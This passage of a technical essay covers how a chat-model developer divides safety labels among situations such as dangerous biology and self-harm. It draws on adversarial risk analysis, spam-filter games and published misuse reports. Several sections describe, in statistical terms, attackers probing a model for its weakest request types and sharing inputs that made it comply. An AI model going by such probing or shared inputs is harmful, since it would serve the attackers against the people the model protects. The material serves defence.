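Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the attacker might know, and chooses the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. But if the attacker can't do the research, he always attacks Y, and the robust choice of protecting both targets saves 480,000 lives instead of 540,000. On average, protecting both targets is better only if the chance that he can do the research is above 62.5%.

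Their last example concerns past data. The defender sees only the bottom row of this table and can improve the defences against one kind of attack.

| Attackers | X attacks that succeeded | Y attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

X looks four times as vulnerable as Y, so the defender strengthens X. Attackers then move to Y, where each group succeeds about twice as often as it did on X. X had looked more vulnerable because nearly all the elite attackers had chosen it. A chat developer can misread logs in the same way, because a low failure rate on one kind of dangerous request may mean only that skilled users have concentrated on another.

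Ezell answered that intelligence analysts obviously take terrorists' knowledge into account when they assess probabilities, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. He also pointed to a crisis-forecasting system, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the attackers have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They quoted an evaluation of the forecasting system, which found that naive models could come close to the same standards mainly by carrying past values forward, a method that on its own misses the start and end of every conflict.

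The critics are right on the narrower point that a probability based only on the defender's information can lead to a bad allocation, but they don't show that a defender can do without probabilities. In the example of X and Y, the best defence depends on how likely the attacker is to discover whether Y would work, which is another probability. Ezell's point about scale also has some merit, because a two-level model needs a description of what attackers want and can do, which is hard to write for terrorism.

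An attacker can send a chat model a request, read the reply and try something else within seconds, usually at little cost. A developer should therefore assume that determined attackers will find out which kinds of request the model fails on most often.

### Ordinary and adversarial users together

Cox's two-level method works directly on the requests A and B. Let $a$ be the number of adversarial requests per million conversations, all for whichever kind has the higher failure rate. As long as B has fewer labels than A, attackers choose B, and the total number of failures per million conversations is

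$$F = 100 \times \frac{5}{n_A} + (1 + a) \times \frac{5}{n_B}, \qquad n_A + n_B = 1{,}000$$

This is smallest when $n_B / n_A = \sqrt{1+a}\,/\,10$, so A and B get equal numbers of labels at $a = 99$. With more attackers, an equal split is still best, because attackers would switch to A if B had more labels.

| Adversarial requests per million conversations | Share of all dangerous requests | Best number of labels for B | Failure rates on A and B | Failures per million | Failures if B keeps 91 labels |
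|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 91 | 0.55% and 5.5% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3% | 167 | 0.60% and 3.0% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 19% | 333 | 0.75% and 1.5% | 1.13 | 1.93 |
| 99 | 50% | 500 | 1% and 1% | 2.00 | 6.05 |
| 900 | 90% | 500 | 1% and 1% | 10.0 | 50.1 |

Three adversarial requests per million conversations nearly double B's labels, because so few ordinary users ask for B. Once about half of the dangerous requests are adversarial, the natural rates no longer affect the best division of labels.

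The developer doesn't need a precise value for $a$. Suppose it plans for $a = 24$ and gives B 333 labels. If there are no attackers, users meet 26% more failures than under the best division. If there are 99 adversarial requests per million, users meet 13% more. Ignoring the attackers would have tripled the failures in the second case.

### Spam filters and the chase through the logs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave an early formal statement of the problem in machine learning in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They noted that nearly all learning methods assume that the source of the data doesn't react to the learner. Some methods allow for concept drift, an older name for a distribution that changes over time, but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself".

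Their framework is a game between a classifier that separates malicious items from innocent ones and an adversary who can alter the malicious items so that they pass as innocent. Each alteration involves some loss to the adversary, who makes it only if the gain from getting through is larger. The team worked out which alterations would get past a standard spam filter with the least loss to the adversary, then built a second filter that accounts for them.

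They tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the standard filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody had altered them. When the simulated spammer responded to the filter, the standard filter missed all 481 and the second filter missed 93. The second filter also blocked no legitimate mail, while the standard filter had blocked two messages.

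Ordinary distribution shift reduced accuracy much less. Filters trained on the mailing list and tested on a different collection of email did only slightly worse than filters trained on that second collection. A filter could therefore look robust in a test on new data and still fail completely against a spammer who reacts to it.

The second filter's result is close to a best case, since the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter predicted and each side knew the other's costs and gains. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to defeat it. Their methods worked on real spam data, so an attacker who starts without this knowledge may soon acquire it.

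Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter respond to each other repeatedly. In one version of the game, they never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter learned to discount whatever the spammer had last relied on, so the spammer stopped using it. The filter then stopped discounting it, and the spammer started using it again.

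A developer who keeps updating frequency weights from the logs can fall into the same cycle. Suppose there are 900 adversarial requests per million conversations, and each month the developer allocates labels in proportion to the square root of the previous month's logged rates, starting from the natural rates. The attackers always move to the kind of request the model handles less well.

| Month | Logged rates of A and B, from the month before | Labels for A and B | What attackers ask for | Failures per million |
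|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 1 | 909 and 91 | B | 50 |
| 2 | 100 and 901 | 250 and 750 | A | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 and 1 | 969 and 31 | B | 147 |
| 4 | 100 and 901 | 250 and 750 | A | 20 |

Each logged rate in the table is exactly right for its month. Dividing the labels equally would have produced 10 failures per million every month. The swings would be smaller if attackers took longer to notice a change, or if earlier labels kept their effect, as they do when a developer adds new labels to old training data.

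Dalvi and colleagues' game suggests that labels can also be used to discourage attacks. If a success is worth up to 50 tries to an attacker, he will give up once the failure rate on both kinds of request is below 2%. Getting both rates that low takes slightly more than 250 labels for each kind. If the developer gives the rest to A, ordinary users meet about 0.69 failures per million conversations, compared with 1.01 when the labels are divided equally. Brown and Cox also recommend making attacks look less worthwhile to the attacker. But some attackers value success more than others, and a developer seldom knows how much more.

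### Coordinated misuse in practice

Published misuse reports give some idea of how concentrated deliberate misuse is and how quickly it changes, though they rarely give its share of traffic. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases that Anthropic found with Clio, its system for grouping similar conversations. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were coordinated. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several high-traffic accounts were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases but published no counts.

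The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude, in breach of its terms.

| Company, according to Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
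| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it named. If the attributions are right, three organisations generated more than 16 million exchanges, and one generated about four fifths of the total. The average account sent nearly 700. A confidence interval that treated the exchanges, or even the accounts, as independent would be far too narrow, because a decision by one company could change most of the traffic.

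When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Banning accounts had a limited effect because new ones replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. This would make the distillation traffic hard to remove cleanly from a log sample.

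These campaigns are evidence of how an organised user behaves when one kind of output becomes more valuable than another. They aren't examples of people looking for dangerous replies, because they targeted Claude's coding and reasoning abilities, which ordinary users also want.

OpenAI's reports concern more harmful aims but contain fewer numbers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, says that OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. This counts only the networks that OpenAI found and chose to report. The full report also describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban, and says that OpenAI increasingly saw such groups use several AI models. The February update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), also says that a group may use different models at different points in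 its work. When a developer's count of some kind of misuse falls, the people responsible may therefore have stopped or moved to a competitor.

These users can also change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and notes that such groups rarely stick to one type. A developer that tracked romance scams and investment scams separately could see one rate fall and the other rise while the same people were still running scams. A single category for organised fraud would give a steadier count.

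On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. It did not disclose how many accounts it had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to refine articles and pitch them to news outlets, and OpenAI found nearly 100 that had appeared under seven false names since July 2025. That is about seven articles a month, which would be too few to show up in any estimate of a rate per 100,000 messages.

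The Russian operation used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for its own superiors, and AI-generated fake material was a minority of its work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI still rated its impact at the second-highest level of a scale for influence operations, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. A propaganda classifier would have missed most of these messages because they were office paperwork. Tamkin and colleagues warn that people who try to avoid detection may also escape Clio, so it is best to treat a count of deliberate misuse as a minimum.

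### How sharing makes a rare input common

The earlier table of tries assumes that each attacker works alone. If 1,000 people each try once for B at a failure rate of 1%, at least one will almost certainly succeed. When that person posts the input that worked, the others can skip the search.

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a month. At the natural rate, 100 of them are requests for B, and the model complies with about one if its failure rate is 1%. Then someone posts an input that worked, a million people see it, and 1% of them try it once. Requests for B now come up 10,100 times a month, or 101 times per million conversations, which is as often as A.

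The number of failures grows much more than the number of requests, because people share inputs that make the model fail. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that the model fails once in 100 tries on every version of the request, or that it nearly always fails on one version in 100 and never on the others. In the second case, a shared input is likely to be one of the versions that nearly always cause a failure. If the model complies with half of the 10,000 copies, it fails about 5,000 times in the month instead of once. The developer's estimate of 1% was correct for requests that people write themselves, but it is a poor guide to the failure rate on copies of an input that somebody picked for its result.

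The misuse reports contain partial evidence of such repetition. In Tamkin and colleagues' second case, many accounts sent the same role-play prompt, and Anthropic saw variations of one distillation prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The accounts were coordinated in both cases, so these cases show an operator repeating an input rather than strangers passing it on. The Grok image edits are better evidence of spread between strangers.

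A widely copied input is easier to find than a rare one. The developer can label replies to that input and its close variants without waiting for a new estimate of the whole category, because speed matters more than precision here. If the 10,000 copies arrive evenly over a 30-day month and the developer fixes the fault within three days, the model complies about 500 times instead of 5,000. The developer should also exclude the copies when estimating the natural rate of B, and plan for the next shared input separately, through the value of $a$.

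## Allocating labels when the weights are uncertain

The square-root division, which gave ordinary users the fewest failures on requests A and B, is a special case of a general rule that accounts for how quickly labels reduce failures. A developer can use the general rule to calculate how much harm a wrong frequency weight would cause and decide how much protection against such errors is worthwhile.

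### The power-law rule

Suppose that $n_s$ labels on situation $s$ bring the failure rate down to $c_s n_s^{-b}$. The constant $c_s$ is larger when the situation is harder for the model, and the exponent $b$ describes how fast labels help. If $b$ is 1, doubling the labels halves the failure rate. If $b$ is 0.5, doubling them cuts it by 29%. With $r_s$ for the situation rate and $v_s$ for severity, expected harm is

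$$H = \sum_s r_s v_s c_s\, n_s^{-b}$$

One more label on situation $s$ reduces this by about $b\, r_s v_s c_s\, n_s^{-(1+b)}$. If that reduction were larger in one situation than in another, moving a label between them would lower the total. At the best division the reductions are therefore equal, which gives

$$n_s \propto (r_s v_s c_s)^{1/(1+b)}$$

This is how the rule divides the 10,000 labels in the running example if all four situations are equally hard. Some rows add up to 10,001 because of rounding.

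| $b$ | Ordinary tasks | Medical or legal advice | Signs of acute self-harm risk | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,035 | 1,079 | 1,079 | 6,808 |
| 0.5 | 1,269 | 1,315 | 1,315 | 6,102 |
| 1 | 1,587 | 1,630 | 1,630 | 5,153 |
| 2 | 1,913 | 1,947 | 1,947 | 4,194 |

The rule spreads labels more evenly when returns diminish faster. With $b = 1$, it allocates labels in proportion to the square root of rate times severity, so dangerous biology gets 5,153 labels instead of the 7,723 it got when the allocation was proportional to rate times severity.

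With $b = 1$ and equally hard situations, proportional allocation and an even split of 2,500 labels per situation cause the same expected harm, 38% more than the square-root rule. The first section's tenfold error, which cut the labels for dangerous biology from 7,723 to 2,532, would reduce expected harm by about 1% on this learning curve, because 7,723 labels were too many.

To estimate $b$, a developer can train one model on half the labels and another on all of them. If the failure rate falls from 4% to 3%, $b$ is $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.4. With 1,000 test replies per model, the margin of error on that one-point drop is about 1.6 points, so the estimate is very rough. But it doesn't need to be accurate. If the true value is 0.5 and the developer assumes 1, expected harm in the example is only 1.4% above the minimum.

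With only a handful of labels, the formula can predict a failure rate above 100%. With enough labels, it predicts a rate near zero, although some failures persist however many labels a developer buys. It also treats situations separately, but labels on medical questions may improve answers about self-harm. Where that happens, the best division probably gives more labels to the situation whose labels most improve answers in the others.

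### Neyman's rule for measurement

Labels used for measurement need a different rule. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) showed that, for a fixed total number of samples, the estimate of a population total has the smallest variance when the number drawn from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation. Even a large stratum needs few samples if its members are all alike.

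Neyman had used such adjustments in a Warsaw survey of the Polish working class. Workers were numerous in some districts and almost absent in others, so sampling the same percentage of districts everywhere would have wasted effort. But he warned against dropping the strata with few workers, since together they might contain as many workers as the other strata, and the workers' families there might live quite differently.

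For expected harm, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\sum_s \frac{r_s^2 v_s^2 f_s(1-f_s)}{n_s}$$

where $f_s$ is the failure rate, and the best division is $n_s \propto r_s v_s \sqrt{f_s(1-f_s)}$. Suppose the model fails in 3% of cases in the first three situations and 1% in dangerous biology. Of 10,000 measurement labels, dangerous biology should then get 6,642, more than the 5,153 it gets for training.

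The two rules can produce very different allocations. If the model fails almost every time in a situation, the outcome hardly varies, so a few labels are enough to measure the failure rate, but the situation may need more training labels than any other. If the model fails half the time and training on more labels doesn't help, the situation needs many labels for measurement but none for training. The same labels can't be used for both purposes, because a model's failure rate on examples it was trained on will look too low. A developer should therefore set aside part of the budget for measurement and divide it among situations separately.

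Neyman's rule requires the standard deviations before the survey has measured them. Neyman cautioned that a wrong adjustment can produce a larger variance than sampling in proportion to size. In the example, suppose the developer believes that the model fails in 0.01% of dangerous biology cases when it actually fails in 1%. The rule then assigns 1,658 labels to those cases, and the variance is 2.8 times the minimum. Dividing the labels in proportion to rate times severity would give a variance only 7% above the minimum. If early tests found no failures and the developer concluded that the rate was zero, the rule would assign no labels to those cases, so nobody would discover the error.

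*Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, studies compromises between proportional and Neyman allocation and proves that small changes in the mix hardly matter near the best compromise. Averaging the two divisions in the example reduces the variance from 2.8 times the minimum to 1.15 times.

### What a wrong weight costs

For training labels with $b = 1$, suppose a situation should get a share $p$ of the budget and the developer's estimate of its rate is wrong by a factor of $k$. Every other weight is correct. If $H^*$ is the lowest achievable expected harm, then

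$$\frac{H}{H^*} = 1 + p(1-p)\left(\sqrt{k} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} - 2\right)$$

The result is the same whether the estimate is $k$ times too high or $k$ times too low. Dangerous biology should get 51.5% of the labels, which is close to the worst case because $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half. This table shows the effect of underestimating its rate. The last column repeats the calculation for $b = 0.5$.

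| Rate too low by a factor of | Labels for dangerous biology, $b = 1$ | Expected harm relative to the minimum, $b = 1$ | The same, $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,292 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 2.5 | 4,021 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2,516 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 961 | 3.02 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 325 | 8.41 | 4.08 |

A 2.5-fold error, the largest that changed prefixes caused in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4, raises expected harm by about 5%. Few developers would notice that, so reducing the error further is seldom worth much effort. A 100-fold error triples expected harm, as does underestimating both the rate and the severity tenfold.

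Total harm does not show who is affected. After the tenfold underestimate, the model fails about twice as often on dangerous biology as it would under the best division of labels, and about 35% less often in the other three situations. An overestimate would raise total harm by the same 37%, but the model would fail less often on dangerous biology and ordinary users would meet more than twice as many failures.

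### Errors in operational profiles

Software engineers studied the same question for tests. Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, studied how errors in the profile affect the frequency of failures in use. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, used randomly generated program structures and four estimation models, and found that the error in the reliability estimates grows nonlinearly with the error in the profile. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, worked with one real system whose faults they already knew, and reported that profile errors did not heavily affect the accuracy of the models' predictions. These two findings are compatible if the profile errors in the 1996 study were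 moderate, because an effect that grows nonlinearly can be small at first, as in the table above.

The average for a whole program may also hide large changes in its rarely used parts. Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, modelled programs as components that pass control to one another with given probabilities. They then varied those probabilities and calculated an upper limit on how much each component's share of use could change. In a variant of a European Space Agency program, the limit was 90% of the original share for the most used component and 650% for the least used. They point out that rarely used components often handle errors and recovery. The situations whose weights have the largest relative errors may therefore also be the severe ones, which matters when allocating labels.

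Bishop worked out how far a reliability guarantee weakens when the profile changes. He began with a single fault that makes a program fail with probability $\lambda$ on each test. The chance that it causes no failure in $T$ tests and then causes one on the next is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. This chance peaks at $\lambda = 1/(T+1)$, because a fault with a higher $\lambda$ will probably have caused a failure already and one with a lower $\lambda$ seldom causes any. It is always below $1/(eT)$. For $N$ faults the upper bound is $N/(eT)$, which is inversely proportional to the number of tests. This is the learning curve with $b = 1$, but Bishop assumes that engineers correct every fault as soon as it appears, and training on a label doesn't guarantee a correction.

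To adapt the limit to a new profile, he multiplied it by

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L} \times \frac{q'_j}{q_j}$$

where $L_j/L$ is the share of the program's code in segment $j$, $q_j$ is how often a test ran that segment, and $q'_j$ is how often it runs in use. His small example has a root segment that always runs and two branches, all of equal length. If testers send half of the runs down each branch and users later send 99% down one of them, $S$ is 1 and the guarantee is unaffected. If testers send 99% down one branch and users split evenly, $S$ is 17, because the neglected branch now runs 50 times as often as in the tests.

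Bishop then tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the test inputs were spread evenly over their range, switching to neither of two other input patterns raised the limit by more than a factor of 1.21. When the test inputs were concentrated in the middle of the range, switching to mostly extreme inputs raised it by a factor of 346. As a check, he measured the failure rates of 12 known faults, and they stayed within the rescaled limits after the input pattern changed.

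He advised adding tests of the least used code, where a changed profile does the most damage. He did not recommend replacing realistic tests with evenly spread ones, because perfectly even coverage is rarely possible and his assumptions needed more testing.

When a changed profile raises expected harm, reallocating the labels can undo only part of the increase. Suppose signs of acute self-harm risk become ten times as common after the developer has divided 10,000 labels by the square-root rule. Expected harm rises to 2.5 times its old level. Dividing the same labels again using the new rate would lower it only to 1.8 times the old level, so the developer needs more labels as well as better weights.

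### Four ways to hedge

To compare the remedies, suppose the developer's best estimate for dangerous biology is 0.1 per 100,000 conversations, with a range from 0.01 to 10. The true rate in the running example is 10, the top of that range. The last three columns give expected harm relative to the lowest harm achievable at each true rate, assuming $b = 1$ and that all situations are equally hard.

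| Rule | Labels for ordinary tasks | Labels for dangerous biology | True rate 0.01 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2,961 | 961 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 3.02 |
| At least 1,500 labels each | 2,784 | 1,500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| Upper end of the range | 1,587 | 5,153 | 1.93 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Minimax regret | 2,378 | 2,740 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| Equal labels | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.38 |

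Setting a minimum number of labels per situation is the easiest method to apply and increases failures on ordinary tasks the least. In this example, it increases them by 6% and cuts the worst outcome from three times the minimum harm to twice. It doesn't require a range for the estimates, only accepting that small ones may be wrong. However, it is hard to justify a particular minimum. The rule of three helps for measurement, since 300 labels without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but there is no equivalent rule for training. With 50 situations, a minimum of 200 labels each would also use up the whole budget.

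Taking the weight from the upper end of the range gives the best protection if the true rate is that high. Minimising the worst possible expected harm leads to the same choice, because harm is always greatest at the highest rate. With this weight, the model fails 87% more often on ordinary tasks than it would with the best estimate. If the true rate is 0.01, expected harm is nearly twice what it could have been.

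Minimax regret limits how far the developer can fall short of the best choice. For each possible allocation of the labels, the developer calculates the expected harm at every rate in the range and divides it by the lowest harm achievable at that rate. The largest of these ratios is the allocation's regret, and the developer chooses the allocation with the smallest regret. Many textbooks subtract instead of dividing, which would give the high rates more influence. In the example, this method gives dangerous biology 2,740 labels and keeps expected harm within 29% of the lowest achievable at every rate in the range. Failures on ordinary tasks are 25% more frequent than with the allocation based on the best estimate.

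The guarantee depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the developer raised the upper limit from 10 to 100 per 100,000, dangerous biology would get about 4,020 labels and the guarantee would weaken to 57%. People who are nervous about a situation can get more labels for it by proposing a higher upper limit, and the method has no way to check whether that limit is reasonable.

Equal division does almost as well as minimax regret here and needs no estimate of the rates. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), a training method from 2019, would also lead to equal division in this example. It minimises the loss (the quantity that training reduces) of the worst-performing group of examples. After each training step, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, then rescales the weights to add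 up to one. Groups on which the model does badly gain influence until the losses are equal. When situations are equally hard, equal failure rates require equal numbers of labels.

The method ignores how common each group is, which is useful when the frequencies are unknown. It works poorly when one group is hard for reasons that training can't fix. If medical advice were ten times as hard as the other three situations, equal failure rates would require spending 7,692 of the 10,000 labels on medical advice, and expected harm would be 2.4 times the minimum. Disagreement among labelers can have the same effect, because the loss on examples with contradictory labels never falls very low and the method keeps adding weight to their group. If a large network can memorise every training example, the loss reaches zero in all groups and the group weights stop having any effect, even though the network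 may still fail on new inputs from the rare group.

### Large weights on few examples

Group DRO changes how much each existing example counts in training, and a developer can also set these weights by hand. Suppose the 10,000 labels come from a random sample of traffic, so the four situations have 9,489, 500, 10 and 1 of them. To make training reflect expected harm, the developer could weight each example by its severity, from 1 for an ordinary task to 100,000 for dangerous biology.

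The single example about dangerous biology would then carry 77% of the total weight. The effective sample size, calculated the same way as for reweighted conversations, would be 1.7 instead of 10,000. If the labeler misjudged that one reply, most of the training signal would push the model in the wrong direction.

Training also becomes unstable. A model usually learns from small batches of examples. With batches of 64, this example would appear in about one of every 156 batches, where it would count over 500 times as much as the other 63 examples together, on average. Smaller training steps would keep it from changing the model too abruptly, but the model would then learn very slowly from everything else.

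Developers often cap the weights. A cap of 1,000 raises the effective sample size to about 83, but it cuts dangerous biology's share of the total weight from 77% to 3%, so training no longer reflects the harm the developer set out to reduce. Collecting more examples of dangerous biology avoids this trade-off. Under the square-root division, dangerous biology has 5,153 labels, each example needs only about three times the weight of an ordinary one, and the effective sample size is about 7,900. Frequency weights are more useful for deciding which labels to collect than for correcting a lopsided dataset afterwards.

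### When there are twenty rare situations

The hedges above look better than they are because they protect only one situation. Suppose the list contains 19 more rare situations with the same severity as dangerous biology, the same best estimate of 0.1 per 100,000 and the same range. One of the twenty actually occurs at a rate of 10 per 100,000 and the others at 0.1, but the developer doesn't know which one.

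| Rule | Labels for ordinary tasks | Labels for the common one of the twenty | Expected harm relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 1,048 | 340 | 2.56 |
| Upper end of every range | 147 | 478 | 3.02 |
| Equal labels for all 23 situations | 435 | 435 | 2.32 |
| Correct rates | 802 | 2,604 | 1.00 |

Using the upper end for every situation is now worse than ignoring the uncertainty. The extra labels are split among twenty situations, so the one that matters gets only 138 of them, and ordinary tasks lose six sevenths of their labels. This is the usual objection to precaution in allocation, that guarding against everything spreads the labels too thinly. It applies less to equal division, but even that leaves expected harm at more than twice the minimum.

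Finding out which situation is common would help far more than any hedge. A sample of a million conversations should contain about 100 cases of the common situation and one of each of the others. Running a small model over that sample would cost about $450 at the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for the extraction step in Clio, although people would still have to check the flagged conversations. A developer with a long list of situations should therefore hold back some of the labels until it has counted how often each situation occurs, and use the upper end of the range only for one or two situations that it can't count.

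### Choosing prompts as training proceeds

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a pilot sample to individual prompts. It covers a kind of training in which a model answers each prompt many times and learns from the difference between its better and worse answers. The model learns nothing from a prompt if its answers are all right or all wrong. The paper's method, Pilot-Commit, first generates some of the answers, for example 32 of 128, for three times as many prompts as it needs. It then generates the remaining answers only for prompts where between 12.5% and 75% of the first answers are correct.

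On mathematics problems, with 64 or 128 answers per prompt, models needed between a third and almost a half fewer answers to reach a target accuracy than under the standard method. With only 16 answers per prompt, the pilot is too small to be a good guide to which prompts should get the rest of the budget, and the saving ranged from almost nothing to about 30%.

Kim and colleagues checked the answers automatically and did not use human labels, frequencies or severities. Their thresholds would be dangerous for rare failures. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 1% of the time, it succeeds 99% of the time, and the method would class the prompt as too easy. There is a 72% chance that all 32 pilot answers would be harmless, and the method would then drop the prompt from later pilots. For a severe situation, a developer would have to set the upper threshold much closer to 100% and use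 a larger pilot.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) directs human labels to the comparisons that a language model has probably judged wrongly. The language model first labels every pair of replies. A reward model trained on those labels then scores the same pairs, and the method ranks them by how strongly the scores support the label. It keeps the labels that the scores strongly support and reverses those they clearly contradict, without human review. People label the doubtful pairs in between, starting with those ranked closest to the reversed ones, and the process repeats with a new reward model. The paper reports that this matched the quality of full human labelling on two public datasets with 6–7% of the human effort.

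This works as long as the language model's mistakes stand out from its correct judgements. If the language model makes the same mistake every time in a rare situation, the reward model may learn the mistake and strongly support the wrong labels, so none of them go to people. Reversing labels automatically is also harder to defend where one wrong label could affect how a model answers someone in danger. A developer can limit both risks by dividing the human labels among situations with the power-law rule, using a method like this one to choose examples within each situation, and also sending people a random sample of the confident labels.

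### Deliberately difficult test sets

Labels on difficult examples are valuable because they expose more failures. If the model fails on 1% of ordinary conversations about self-harm and on 50% of a set selected for difficulty, you find 50 times as many failures in the selected set with the same number of labels. But the failure rate from that set can't go into the formula for expected harm.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes its Production Benchmarks as deliberately challenging and built around cases that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle ideally. It states that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. The addendum compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August 2025 with the 3 October update by the share of replies that did not break the relevant policy.

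| Test set | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis or mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The August model failed on 72.7% of the mental health set. Multiplying this by OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania gives about 7 bad replies per 100,000 messages, but the true figure could be far lower.

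The large gains on the first two sets also need careful interpretation. OpenAI built both sets after the August model's release, around failures of existing models, so the old model was bound to score badly on them. The scores show that the update fixed many known failures, but checking whether it introduced others would require a fresh random sample from the same situations.

A developer can use the difficult set to choose training examples and compare models on known weaknesses. The failure rates used to allocate labels should come from random samples within each situation, with the sample sizes set by a compromise between Neyman's rule and proportional sampling.

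### Which rule to use

The costs in this table come from the running example, with $b = 1$ wherever they depend on the learning curve. A developer can combine rules, for instance by setting a minimum for every situation and applying minimax regret to the situation whose rate is least certain.

| What is uncertain | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rates, by a factor of up to three | Power-law rule with the best estimates | Up to 8% more expected harm from one wrong rate |
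| One rate, over several orders of magnitude | Minimax regret | Up to 29% more expected harm, and more if the range is wider |
| Small estimates whose range nobody can state | A minimum number of labels each | 6% more failures on ordinary tasks, but a long list exhausts the budget |
| One severe situation that is probably undercounted | Correct the known bias, or use the upper end of the range | Up to 87% more failures on ordinary tasks |
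| Many rare situations, any of which may be common | Hold labels back and count first | Delay, and the expense of searching the logs |
| All rates | Equal labels | 38% more expected harm at the true rates |
| How many users seek out failures | Equal failure rates on equally severe requests | More failures for ordinary users if few people attack |
| Failure rates, when the labels are for measurement | Halfway between proportional and Neyman allocation | 15% more variance when the assumed failure rate is 100 times too low |

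## Checking the weights after release and revising them

Once a product has been in general use for a few weeks, the developer can compare its forecasts with real counts. The comparison is valid only if both measure the same thing, so the developer has to prepare it before the release.

### Recording the forecast

For each situation, the developer records the predicted rate with a range, the definition and unit, the exact version of the classifier, and the traffic and dates that the later count will cover. Fixing the dates in advance stops anyone from choosing the weeks that best match the prediction. To check its forecasts for GPT-5.4, OpenAI counted from 7 to 21 days after the release, which kept people's first experiments with the new model out of the sample.

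The record should include the figures behind each forecast, because mistakes in them can change the result of the comparison. Williams and colleagues registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method, and discovered it only after seeing the outcomes. They also had to recompute GPT-5's older test scores, because OpenAI had changed some graders since that model's release.

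### One revision of the running example

Suppose the developer in the running example divided its 10,000 labels by the square-root rule. After the release, it classifies 100,000 random conversations without error. It then combines each forecast with the new count, using the earlier error-factor formula for combining sources. If the new count is 20 cases, sampling error gives it an error factor of about 1.55.

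| Situation | Forecast per 100,000 (range) | Count | Revised rate | Labels before | Labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 94,890 | 93,790 | 93,806 | 1,587 | 1,342 |
| Medical or legal advice | 5,000 (4,000–6,250) | 6,100 | 6,085 | 1,630 | 1,528 |
| Signs of acute self-harm risk | 100 (50–200) | 90 | 91 | 1,630 | 1,320 |
| Requests bearing on dangerous biology | 10 (4–25) | 20 | 17.6 | 5,153 | 5,809 |

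Every count fell within its forecast range, so the forecasts were sound. The best estimate for dangerous biology still rises by three quarters, with a new range of about 12 to 26. Medical advice gets fewer labels even though it became more common, because dangerous biology now takes a larger share of the same budget.

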